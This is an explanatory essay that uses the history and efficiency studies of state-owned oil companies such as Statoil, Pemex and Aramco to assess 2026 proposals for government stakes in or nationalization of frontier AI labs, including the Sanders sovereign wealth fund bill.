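# What the record of national oil companies predicts for nationalized frontier AI labs

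## What national oil companies are, and what nationalizing an AI lab could mean

A national oil company is an oil company that a state owns or controls through a large shareholding. Examples include Saudi Aramco, Mexico's Pemex, Malaysia's Petronas and Norway's Equinor (Statoil until 2018). Private oil companies, such as ExxonMobil, belong mainly to private shareholders. National oil companies produce most of the world's oil and natural gas, according to *Oil and Governance* (Victor, Hults and Thurber), a Stanford volume with fifteen case studies of such companies. In 2023, the International Energy Agency estimated their share of world output at more than half.

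Governments have owned oil companies for over a century. Some of these companies stayed technically strong throughout, while others lost their experts, their good safety records or their political independence. This history became relevant to AI in 2026, when American politicians began to discuss ideas for public ownership of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Strictly, nationalization means transferring a private company, or control over it, to the state. Much of the press uses the word for all of these ideas, though several fall well short of that.

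### Why states own oil companies

The first reason to nationalize an oil company is money. Suppose a barrel costs $15 to produce, including a normal profit for the producer, and sells for $70. The other $55 is resource rent, income beyond what it takes to keep the producer in business. A government can try to collect the rent through taxes and royalties, but then it has to argue with the company about what the barrel cost to produce, and owning the company looks like a way to avoid that dispute.

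Security of supply and sovereignty are also motives. Armies and factories stop without fuel, and where a foreign firm ran a country's main export, many citizens saw it as a foreign power on their soil. Victor and colleagues add that rulers use the company to stay in office by handing out benefits to influential elites or to the population at large, a motive that governments rarely advertise.

In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, to secure oil for its navy. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, was converting its ships from domestic coal to oil, which Britain lacked. Parliament approved about £2 million for the purchase. The government took two board seats with a veto and promised in writing not to interfere in ordinary commercial business.

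Mexico nationalized its oil to assert its sovereignty. In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the foreign oil companies after they defied a supreme court ruling in a wage dispute, and Pemex took over their fields. The quarrel over compensation lasted until 1947.

Most of today's state ownership of oil dates from the 1970s. Algeria, Libya and Iraq took over foreign operations early in the decade, and Venezuela followed on January 1, 1976. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages, raising its stake from 25 percent in 1973 to 60 percent in 1974 and 100 percent by 1980. Norway founded Statoil as a new company in 1972, without expropriating anyone.

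### The owner's problem

Buying an oil company's shares doesn't give a government the knowledge held by its managers and engineers. They know how much oil a field holds and what a well should cost, and the ministry's officials get most of their information from them. If the company asks for $8 billion to develop a field that needs $6 billion, an official without engineers of their own has no good way to detect the extra $2 billion, which may go to padded contracts or a project the chief executive favors.

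Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an owner (the principal) depends on someone (the agent) who has better information and different interests. Private shareholders have this problem too, but they can watch a share price, compare the firm with its rivals, and sell their shares. A ministry that owns all of a domestic monopoly can do none of these things.

The second half of the problem is that the government wants several things at once. Nearly all private shareholders want their shares to be worth more, whatever else they disagree about. But within a government, the finance ministry wants cash this year, the energy ministry wants output in ten years, and the governing party wants cheap petrol before the election. Tasks that the state gives its company for social or political ends are called non-commercial mandates. Victor and colleagues' examples include providing employment,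 subsidizing fuel and finding good jobs for the politically connected.

National oil companies often have both commercial and social goals, and governments rely on their managers for information. Each problem makes the other worse. When profits fall at a company that also sells subsidized fuel, its managers can blame the subsidy, and they may be right. To find out, the ministry would need the company's cost data, which it gets from those same managers.

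An AI lab would put its public owner in much the same position. An official who has to approve a training run costing billions would want to know whether a smaller run would be enough and whether the safety tests were meaningful, but many of the people best able to answer would work at the lab.

### Five forms, from a government laboratory to no shares at all

How much of this problem a government takes on depends on what it acquires.

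| Form | What the state gets | Precedent | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency or national laboratory | The whole organization, inside the public sector | US national laboratories | National labs after a market collapse (August 2026) |
| Wholly owned company | All the shares; the firm keeps its own board and accounts | Pemex, Petronas | None among the main 2026 plans |
| Controlling stake | Enough votes to steer the board | Anglo-Persian in 1914, Equinor today | Bernie Sanders's 50 percent public stake (June 2026) |
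| Stake without votes | A share of the gains | Nearest case: the passive US stake in Intel | OpenAI's 5 percent idea and Donald Trump's talks (June to October 2026) |
| Control without ownership | Powers from law or contract | US telephone lines, 1918–19 | "Soft nationalization" (2024) |

**National laboratories.** The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose the most complete takeover in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, dated August 14, 2026. They think the labs may never be sustainably profitable, because a frontier model is expensive to train, loses its value within months, and competes with Chinese and open models that are free to download. They argue that the state should take over the labs if investors reach the same conclusion and the companies fail.

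It would then split each lab in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centers would become a locally or regionally owned utility, with strict rules on what it charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would come into line with the civil service. This pay rule is stricter than the practice at existing American national laboratories. The government owns those laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them and employ the staff outside the civil-service scale.

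**A wholly owned company** is the usual arrangement in oil, and the United States has used it elsewhere. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which brought electricity to a poor rural region in the 1930s, is a federal corporation. Senator Sanders, Trump, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders do not propose this arrangement for AI. Others call for outright nationalization without specifying a corporate form. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs.

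**A controlling stake.** Of these plans, only the one from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has a full legal text. He introduced it in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock. A company with 100 shares outstanding would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so the public would hold half and an investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. After that, a lab would owe the fund one new share for every share it issued, including those it gave engineers as pay.

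The tax covers any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, and the bill defines AI broadly enough to include data centers, chips and advanced robotics. For model developers, the threshold is a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A firm like Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest, and the tax would apply to the AI business.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for cause. The commission would cast all the fund's votes and put as many directors on each board as the fund's shares allow. Exactly half the votes is one short of a majority, but in most companies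 it would still be enough for control because the other shareholders rarely vote as a bloc.

The bill instructs the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but does not rank these goals. It also protects the fund's directors from legal challenge when they pursue these goals against the company's financial interest. The law would therefore create an owner with several goals from the first day, much like an oil ministry.

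Sanders put the first annual dividend at about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying that to some 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year. The bill lets Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value annually, so the fund would need to hold about $6.8 trillion in stock, and the companies together would have to be worth twice that. The fund could not be forced to sell shares to raise the money. Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but conceded that many of the companies make no profit yet.

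**The government could hold a stake with no votes, or too few to matter.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been pitching a government stake to the Trump administration for about a year before the public heard of it in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) described a version in which OpenAI would donate the equity, the shares would go into a public fund, and households might receive a dividend. *Trump* (Axios, 2026) put the stakes under discussion at 1 to 5 percent. President Trump told reporters on June 5 that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing", and that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics.

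On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, in talks still at an early stage. That stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Other labs might have to give up 5 percent too, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the administration both say they have not discussed a government stake in Anthropic (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

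It is unclear whether the shares would carry votes, because the White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Even with votes, a 5 percent stake would give the government little control unless it also asked for a golden share, which lets its holder veto specified decisions. The government has a golden share in U.S. Steel and can use it to block plant closures.

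Stakes like these are no longer unusual in the US. The Trump administration holds equity, warrants or golden shares in about 20 private companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Other governments have invested directly in AI. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, and China has invested through state-backed venture funds for more than a decade, often with decision rights, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

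**Control without ownership.** A government can also take charge of the decisions it cares about without taking ownership of the company. The US government did this with the telephone network in the First World War. President Wilson put the lines under the Post Office in June 1918 and returned them in July 1919. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) compares this episode with the current plans.

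Since 2024, AI governance researchers have called the gradual version "soft nationalization." In this account, the government adds controls one at a time as its security worries grow. It might begin by monitoring the labs, then vet their customers and key staff, restrict what they publish, and allocate computing power. Officials mostly want a say over a few things, such as cyberweapons and China's access to the technology, and they can get it without taking ownership, so full nationalization remains a last resort. One objection is that officials who were frightened enough of the technology would push through the legal and financial obstacles to full nationalization. Another is that enough controls combined would be hard to distinguish from ownership.

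Some of this has already happened. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and lifted them at the start of July 2026. A June 2 executive order asks labs to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models is another example.

### Where the plans stand after the November elections

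Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which removes one obstacle to the Sanders bill, S. 4825. Roll Call had judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. But the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders or an ally would have to reintroduce it, and it would then need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis in Transformer, called strong AI legislation much more likely than before the vote, with the same caveat about the signature. Even if the bill became law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

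In an interview that TIME published on October 1, before the vote, Trump said no to nationalizing the labs. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He added that the 10 percent Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. The election did not change who is president, so the talks depend on him as much as they did in the summer. If the 5 percent plan needs an act of Congress, though, he will now need Democratic votes, and some Democrats may ask for more than 5 percent. He also has critics on his own side. Lichtenberg reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in June that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government.

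Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan was waiting for investors, and soft nationalization doesn't depend on any single vote, so the elections affect both only indirectly.

### What Anthropic's share sale did to the price

Anthropic went public on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the stock closed its first day up 17 percent, at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, which implies a valuation near $2.2 trillion.

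Schneier and Nathan Sanders left the timing open and expected the labs to try to go public before the bubble burst, so this does not refute them. But their condition has not been met, and a government acting now would pay a boom price. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the state takes private property, and courts normally measure that by market value. At the first-day closing price, all of Anthropic would cost at least $1.75 trillion. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research and development portfolio at $200 billion a year, so buying Anthropic would take almost nine years of that spending, before the cost of buying OpenAI.

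The oil states of the 1970s got far better terms. Venezuela paid the foreign companies about $1 billion, based on book value, which is what the wells and equipment had cost minus depreciation. It paid almost nothing for future profits, arguing that the oil in the ground had always belonged to the nation. Future profits are most of what Anthropic's shareholders think they own, and no American government has a claim on a lab equivalent to Venezuela's claim on its oil. The Sanders bill tries to create one by declaring AI a public resource made from humanity's collective knowledge.

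A government that paid the full market price for every Anthropic share on the stock exchange might still not control the company. Fortune reported in October that, according to Anthropic's filing, a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. The government would also need the founders and the trustees to agree, or a law to override them.

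Under the Sanders bill, the government would receive newly issued shares, so existing shareholders would bear the cost instead of the Treasury. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 50 percent stake in Anthropic would take about $875 billion from them. Before November, the shareholders were mainly founders, staff and large private investors. They now include anyone who bought at $83 or above, so many more people have a reason to oppose the tax or sue over it.

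Small stakes have also become more expensive. Five percent of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion when Deutscher calculated it in July, and $87.5 billion at the close of its first day of trading. The government would still pay nothing for a donated stake, but shareholders would be giving away nearly twice as much. The share price doesn't affect what the Treasury spends on export controls and model reviews.

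## The view that state ownership lowers performance

Even if the government got its shares for free, a nationalized lab might do worse work. Many economists would expect that. Oil is one of the better industries for testing this, because state and private companies of similar size produce the same thing and sell it in the same world market.

### Who gains and who pays

Economists used to describe state companies as a remedy for market failure, because a government that cared about everyone's welfare would run a monopoly or a polluting industry better than private owners would. Shleifer and Vishny argued in *Politicians and Firms* (1994) that the record contradicted this. ILVA, the Italian state steel company, employed people at a plant near Naples that never produced anything. American cities that ran their own services typically employed 20 to 30 percent more people than private contractors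 did for the same output. In French-speaking Africa, governments that had put managers on performance contracts often abandoned the contracts once the managers began laying people off.

In Shleifer and Vishny's account, politicians knowingly keep the company overstaffed because the surplus workers and their unions support them. This differs from the case of an official who overpays because they can't tell whether an oil field needs $6 billion or $8 billion.

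Suppose a politician wants a company to employ 1,000 people it doesn't need, at $100,000 a year each. If the state owns the whole company, the $100 million comes out of profits that would have gone to the treasury. That costs each of 340 million Americans about 30 cents, which is too little for them to protest. Private owners would lose the $100 million themselves, so they would refuse unless the politician offered a subsidy, which the finance ministry would have to approve.

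Shleifer and Vishny write the net cost to the treasury as T = αt + (1 − α)wL, where α is the share of the profits that belongs to private owners, t is the subsidy, and wL is the wage bill for the unneeded workers. In a fully state-owned company α is zero, so the treasury pays the full $100 million. If private investors own half the company but the politician still controls it, and there is no subsidy, the treasury and the investors each bear $50 million. The politician then gets the same jobs at half the cost to the treasury.

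Shleifer and Vishny distinguish control of a company from ownership of its profits. Where bribery is rare, managers who control staffing run a leaner company. Selling shares while politicians keep control can make things worse. The Sanders bill would create roughly that arrangement at every large lab, since the government would hold half the shares and probably control the board.

Politicians also want cheap fuel and early cash. *A model of the operation and development of a National Oil Company* (Hartley and Medlock, 2008) compares a private oil company with a state company that uses similar technology. The private company maximizes the present value of its profits, while the state company also gets credit for jobs and for cheap fuel at home. If a worker costs $100,000 and the government values the job at $30,000, the state company treats the worker as a $70,000 expense.

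A government that needs money before the next election also discounts future revenue more steeply. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, $100 of revenue ten years away is worth $46 today, but at 15 percent it is worth $25, so the company puts off investments that would take years to pay off. These goals reinforce one another. Cheap fuel raises demand at home, and the company hires more people and pumps faster to meet it. Output and cash look good for some years, then fall below what a private company would have had.

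Iran sold gasoline for 10 cents a liter in the mid-2000s, according to the Baker Institute's *The Changing Role of National Oil Companies in International Energy Markets* (2007). Demand grew so much that Iran, a major oil exporter, was spending billions of dollars a year on imported gasoline. Such subsidies are also hard to withdraw. Indonesia's fuel subsidies had reached almost a quarter of the government's budget by 1998–99. When President Suharto agreed to raise prices under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, riots followed and he lost office.

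*Efficiency of National Oil Companies (NOCs) and some implications for GOM exploration*, by Hartley, Medlock and Eller, lists incentives for good management that state companies lack. Bad management at a private firm lowers the share price, and someone can then buy the firm cheaply and replace the managers. Nobody can take over Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, this way. Debt doesn't threaten Pemex with bankruptcy either if the government guarantees its loans. State company managers may also lose their jobs over a failure but get little credit for a success, which makes them cautious.

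Investors have less power to discipline managers at frontier labs than at a typical private company. At Anthropic, the founders' single share and the trust's power over the board already make a hostile takeover nearly impossible, though unhappy investors can still sell. Nationalizing Anthropic would therefore remove less discipline than nationalizing ExxonMobil would.

### The case against nationalizing AI

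Opponents of AI nationalization expect politicians to ask the labs for similar favors. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that future administrations could require union labor or American-made equipment in government data centers, which would make the centers slower and more expensive to build. Cheap access to models would be the closest equivalent to cheap gasoline, and the household dividend would most resemble early cash, since a lab that pays out money now has less to spend on training its next model.

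Adam Thierer makes the broadest case for this view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to small stakes as well as full ownership, because officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and companies would work on pleasing officials instead of customers. He thinks bureaucracies are good at preserving what already exists, but some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also cites OECD reports that describe politically motivated interference, patronage and unclear lines of responsibility in state companies.

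Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation. But one of his main historical examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares and ended up protecting the airlines from competition. The government didn't own those airlines, so the example is stronger evidence against industry regulators than against state ownership.

U.S. Steel is a better example for Thierer. He points out that the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That share gives the government no claim on profits, so private owners bear the whole cost of keeping the plant open. In Shleifer and Vishny's formula, the private owners' share of profits (α) is one and the subsidy is zero, which is the cheapest arrangement for a politician.

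The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) also warns against profit-sharing deals: "Government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction." Washington would be the labs' customer, regulator, subsidizer and shareholder at once, and it would be hard to tell which decisions were still private. "Inevitably" is too strong, though. Britain held a controlling stake in BP's forerunner from 1914, yet Wolf's *Does Ownership Matter?* (2008) mentions the argument that BP was never a proper national oil company because the state never interfered in its commercial operations.

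David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make benefits depend on approved behavior (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). No oil company could do any of that, so studies of oil companies' efficiency provide no evidence for or against this fear.

### Measuring the gap

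Economists who compare oil companies often use an efficiency score, which measures each company against the best performers in the sample. In a hypothetical sample of three companies, A earns $2 billion a year with 1,000 employees, B earns $1 billion with 1,000, and C earns $1 billion with 2,000. If employees are the only input, A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.25.

Oil reserves can be added as a second input. A and B have a billion barrels each, and C has 100 million. C's score then rises to 1 because it earns $10 per barrel of reserves, more than any other company, while A earns $2. B's score stays at 0.5. B may still have excellent engineers, since it would also score 0.5 if it sold as much fuel as A but its government halved the price.

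Eller, Hartley and Medlock (2007) scored 80 companies on how much revenue they earned from 2002 to 2004 relative to their employees, oil reserves and gas reserves. State companies averaged 0.27, as Wolf reports, against 0.40 for the whole sample and 0.73 for the five largest private companies. A company with a score of 0.27 earns about a quarter of what the best performers would earn with the same staff and reserves. In the later version by Hartley and colleagues, which covered 78 companies, full state ownership was associated with a score 0.24 lower, after controlling for the share of a company's business that came from selling refined products.

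Al-Obaidan and Scully (1991) used older data, on 44 companies between 1976 and 1982. According to Wolf's summary, they found that state companies were 61 to 65 percent as technically efficient as private ones, meaning they got a little less than two-thirds as much output from the same inputs. Dittrick's 2007 Oil & Gas Journal report on the Eller group's research gave almost the same figure, 60 to 65 percent, for fully state-owned companies. The figure was 35 percent for those that also had to sell fuel at subsidized prices.

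Wolf's own study is larger, with 1,001 annual observations of 87 companies. It covers the world's 50 biggest oil and gas companies in each year from 1987 to 2006. He used regressions to control for factors such as the oil price and the mix of drilling and refining. The ranges below compare a fully state-owned company outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, with a private one, and each range comes from two versions of the same regression.

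| Measure | State company compared with private |
|---|---|
| Employees for the same assets | 23 to 71 percent more |
| Output from the same assets | 7 to 18 percent less |
| Output per employee | 17 to 32 percent less |
| Revenue per unit of output | 8 to 22 percent less |
| Revenue per employee | 17 to 20 percent less |

The evidence is strongest on staffing, where the theory is most specific. State companies were also less profitable. Their return on assets was 7.9 percent against 9.9 percent in one version, and 9.3 percent against 11.0 percent in the other. For a typical company on the list in 2006, with $51 billion in assets, a gap of two percentage points is about $1 billion a year in profit.

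### How much of the gap comes from ownership

OPEC's state companies reverse the result, producing about 70 percent more than private companies did from the same amount of assets, and with fewer employees. Geology is the likely reason. Wolf cites a bank's estimate that the average American well produced 14 barrels a day and the average Middle Eastern well almost 4,000, a gap too large for better management to close. The 70 percent figure is rough, because Wolf had asset figures for OPEC companies in only 47 firm-years, 16 of them Venezuelan and none Saudi. He couldn't measure the quality of any company's fields, so poor fields may also explain part of the gap for state companies outside OPEC.

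Production quotas lower the efficiency scores of national oil companies in OPEC countries. These countries hold back oil to support the price, and every barrel they leave in the ground counts as an input that earned nothing. In 2004 Saudi Aramco earned 40 cents for each barrel of its reserves, according to Hartley and colleagues, while ExxonMobil earned more than $12. Some of the reported reserves may not exist. Kuwait raised its reported reserves by 50 percent in 1985 without a matching discovery, apparently because OPEC had decided to base quotas on reserves.

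N. M. Victor compared about 90 companies in *On Measuring the Performance of National Oil Companies (NOCs)* (2007) and found that the largest private ones were nearly a third better at turning reserves into production. She acknowledged that government strategy, as well as poor performance, could explain the gap. Wolf found the same pattern. He estimated that with 4.4 billion barrels of reserves, a private company would produce 297 million barrels a year, a state company 218 million and an OPEC state company 158 million. He doesn't count the lower output as inefficiency, because a country may sensibly save oil for higher prices or for future generations. The lower output also fits poorly with Hartley and Medlock's theory, which predicts that impatient politicians will make a state company pump faster.

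Cheap fuel and surplus jobs are harder to judge, because they are part of the theory's explanation for the gap between state and private companies. When Eller and her colleagues added the state's shareholding and fuel subsidies to their model, every company scored closer to the best performers, and state companies gained the most. Wolf cautions that such gaps shrink partly as an arithmetic effect of adding variables. In later estimates by Hartley and colleagues, a workforce 10 percent larger went with about 4 percent more revenue at a private company and just over 1 percent more at a fully state-owned one. Once the model allowed for this difference and for cheap fuel, the remaining inefficiency was no longer higher in state companies.

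This could mean that managers of state companies are as capable as those of private companies, but their governments ask them to pursue other goals. Drivers in Tehran did benefit from the cheap fuel that reduced revenue. But Hartley and colleagues argue that cheap fuel and surplus jobs are a wasteful way to share oil money, because they are poorly targeted and ordinary taxes and transfers would work better. For a government deciding whether to nationalize a company, the adjusted figures make state ownership look better than it would be, because the government would make its own demands of the company.

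Profits are also a flawed measure of performance. *Strategy and performance among state-owned and privately-owned companies* (Grant and Cibin, 1995) studied 23 large oil companies from 1980 to 1992. The state companies had much lower labor productivity but almost the same profits, because they dominated their home markets. In Wolf's raw averages, fully state-owned companies were the more profitable group until 1997. They fell behind after the oil price crash of 1998, when private companies cut investment and dropped weaker projects. Taxes also distort the comparison. At a company whose costs are 80 percent of revenue, a tax rate ten points higher would be enough to explain the two-point gap in return on sales that Wolf found in one of his regressions.

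A finance minister might care about revenue rather than any of these measures. *Efficiency or Fiscal Revenue?* (2004) concludes that private companies can't compete with national ones in generating tax revenue for large oil exporters, even though many national companies have a lot of slack.

States also don't choose at random which companies to own. The exporters of the 1970s took over some of the world's richest fields, which makes state ownership look better than it is. Elsewhere, governments have rescued bankrupt companies that would have looked inefficient under any owner. This second bias could also affect comparisons of AI labs. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over labs that have already failed, so a later comparison with the surviving labs would show a gap that existed before the takeover. Comparing a company before and after a change of owner removes part of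 this problem, and in such comparisons Wolf found that profitability rose when the state's share fell.

Later studies disagree. Hartley and Medlock's follow-up, *Changes in the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies*, used data on 61 companies from 2001 to 2009. State companies were still less efficient on the whole, but they were improving faster. *Ownership and dynamic efficiency of petroleum firms* covers almost the same years, 2001 to 2010, but reports that fully state-owned companies did better than both private companies and those with mixed ownership. Its method accounts for the oil and gas reserves that a company carries over from one year to the next. It divides only 32 companies into four ownership groups, so a few unusual companies could change the result. Still, because the findings reverse with the method and the sample, whether state ownership lowers efficiency remains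 unsettled. None of these studies uses data from after 2010, so they miss most of the American shale boom and the price collapse of 2014.

### One company and the average

In 2004 CNOOC, China's offshore oil company, earned $2.7 million per employee, and PetroChina earned $111,000. The Chinese state owned 71 percent of CNOOC and 90 percent of PetroChina. Among private companies, ExxonMobil earned $3.1 million per employee and Russia's Lukoil $233,000. State companies in the data averaged about $1 million and the five private giants $2.9 million, a smaller gap than the one between CNOOC and PetroChina.

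A forecaster who knows only who owns two oil companies should still expect the private one to perform better. But the averages don't justify predicting that a lab's output would fall by 35 or 40 percent as soon as the government bought it. The scores compare separate companies in different countries, and a change of owner wouldn't remove the other differences between them.

For a forecast about a single lab, the causes behind the average are more useful than the average itself. A forecaster can use them by asking whether the new owner would set the lab's prices, payroll and dividends. If a government made a lab sell access to its models at half price and sales volume stayed the same, the lab's revenue and efficiency score would both halve in the first year, even though its engineers and models had not changed.

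## The view that good governance rules keep state firms competent

Some governments set their oil company's prices and payroll themselves, and others leave such decisions to the company's managers. Norway's government mostly leaves them to the managers, and its company, Equinor (formerly Statoil), became a leader in deepwater technology. Pitt (2013), in *Statoil balances state demands with shareholders interests*, called the company "a model for other NOCs" (national oil companies).

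The Natural Resource Governance Institute, a nonprofit that advises countries rich in oil and minerals, and Chatham House, a London think tank, have turned cases like this into general advice. If they are right, the average efficiency gap between state and private companies reflects a mix of well-designed and badly designed state companies, and a government that adopted good rules could expect its company to do better than the average.

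### Norway's three bodies

In late 1969 the American company Phillips Petroleum found Ekofisk, a giant oil field under the Norwegian part of the North Sea. Norway's parliament unanimously adopted a program of "national control" in 1971, and a year later the state divided the work among three public bodies, an arrangement called separation of functions.

The Ministry of Industry made policy and awarded licenses, and a Ministry of Petroleum and Energy later took over both jobs. A new Petroleum Directorate gathered geological data and supervised the companies' work. Statoil, also new, owned shares in the fields and was supposed to make money from them.

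If Statoil asks for more money than a field needs, the ministry can check with the directorate, whose engineers know the field and gain nothing if Statoil grows. Foreign companies benefit too, because the body that checks their plans doesn't compete with them for oil.

Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist, was a director at the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate until 1990. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen 2025) describes how he came to Norway. Al-Kasim had worked for the Western consortium that controlled Iraq's oil. He concluded that its power rested on the people who knew the geology and the equipment, and that a state that seized the wells without them would gain little. In 1968 he moved to Norway, his wife's home country, to find medical treatment for their son. He asked the industry ministry whether it needed a geologist, and became its first.

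In 1972 Al-Kasim and a colleague drafted the proposal for Statoil. An expert committee had recommended a holding company that would own shares in oil ventures but never drill. Al-Kasim wanted a company with its own operations, because he thought the state would otherwise never learn the business. The industry minister, Finn Lied, chose the operating company, though Thomassen thinks Lied might have done so without Al-Kasim's advice.

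From 1973 Statoil received 50 percent of each new license by default. Its stake gave it votes but no government authority over the private companies that shared the license. Those companies had also put their own money into the field, so they had reason to question Statoil's budgets.

Other countries combine policy, regulation and operations. Chatham House's *Report on Good Governance of the National Petroleum Sector* (Lahn, Marcel and colleagues, 2007) puts Norway at one end of a spectrum of how far countries separate these functions, and Malaysia at the other. In Malaysia, all three were separate departments of Petronas, whose head reported directly to the prime minister. The officials and executives who took part in the study agreed that a regulator should be objective, but disagreed about how far to separate it from the company or the ministry.

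### Statoil outgrows the rules

Statoil began with 5 million Norwegian kroner (NOK) in equity and no income. According to Meland's *Contending over capital*, it depended on the state for capital and for permission to borrow. Its privileges soon changed that. Private partners paid its share of the exploration costs until they found oil worth producing, and its stake in the richest fields could rise to 85 percent, enough to outvote everyone else.

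Krogh reports in *Curbing the cash flow* that forecasts from around 1980, based on high oil prices, suggested Statoil might control a third of the government's revenues by 2000. Conservative politicians feared a "state within the state". Civil servants at the oil ministry complained that politicians kept approving Statoil's projects and ignoring the ministry's assessments. The company was well connected. Its chief executive, Arve Johnsen, had been Lied's junior minister in the Labour government, and Lied became chairman in 1974. Although Norway still had its three bodies, Statoil could bypass the other two.

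The Conservatives took office in 1981 and appointed a commission under a Supreme Court judge to propose a reform. The government then made two main changes. It split Statoil's holdings so that the state directly owned part of each field, collecting that share of the revenue and paying that share of the costs. It also changed the voting rules in the licenses Statoil had controlled alone, so that the company needed the support of at least one partner.

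Kvadsheim's *From Statoil to the State* reports that Statoil's stake in the Gullfaks field fell from 85 to 12 percent. Of every NOK 100 that the field earned, 73 would now go straight to the treasury. The government reduced the company's power by taking away cash and votes. It decided against giving politicians more say over Statoil's management because it wanted to keep business and administration separate.

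Labour opposed the plan but offered to negotiate in March 1984, and the parties struck a deal after four meetings in two weeks. In return for its support, Labour got an exemption for Statfjord, Statoil's most important source of income. Statoil thus kept a field that was cheap to run, while the state took on most of the cost of developing new ones. By early 1985 the companies had invested NOK 9.3 billion in Gullfaks, and the state's 73 percent share was about NOK 6.8 billion.

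Then the oil price collapsed in 1986. *Clipping Statoil’s wings and the Statfjord effect* (Meland, 2019) reports that the treasury's net cash flow from petroleum was almost zero in 1988. The state's direct holdings did not earn back their total cost until 1996, eleven years after the reform. But the voting rule worked immediately, removing Statoil's veto when the reform took effect in January 1985. Krogh adds that later governments of different parties respected the deal.

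### Two cost overruns

The reform did nothing about Statoil's refinery at Mongstad, near Bergen. Parliament approved an expansion in 1984 at an estimated cost of NOK 4.2 billion. Stangeland recounts in *When an iceberg grew into a mong* that by April 1988 the cost had passed NOK 12 billion, and Norwegians were using the "mong" as a joke unit of currency worth several billion kroner.

Several safeguards had failed. Norsk Hydro, which owned 30 percent of the old refinery, opposed the expansion, but the government eventually sided with Statoil, according to Stangeland in *Victory over Mongstad expansion*. Hydro pulled out of the project in October 1985, which left no partner to question the budget. The directorate was no help either, because it oversaw oil and gas fields, not refineries.

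The board might have stepped in, but it learned of the problem late. An official report found that Statoil's managers knew in 1985 that the budget would not hold but did not tell the board until June 1987. By then Statoil had signed most of the contracts. Johnsen, however, later wrote that the first warnings came in early 1987. The project also had aims besides profit, including regional policy and Statoil's ambition to work in every part of the oil business.

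Accountability after the fact worked better. Newspapers put the overrun on their front pages in September 1987, and the Auditor-General criticized the company, the ministry and the minister (Eide, *Arve Johnsen's departure*). Six directors, including the chair, resigned on November 20, and Johnsen offered his own resignation two days later. He left on January 15, 1988, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum (2019).

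In *Norway's Evolving Champion*, Thurber and Istad trace both Statoil's overruns and its technical successes partly to state backing, which meant the company faced few consequences for failure. Its engineers could therefore work for years on difficult technology, and some of that work led to breakthroughs and helped create a Norwegian oil-services industry.

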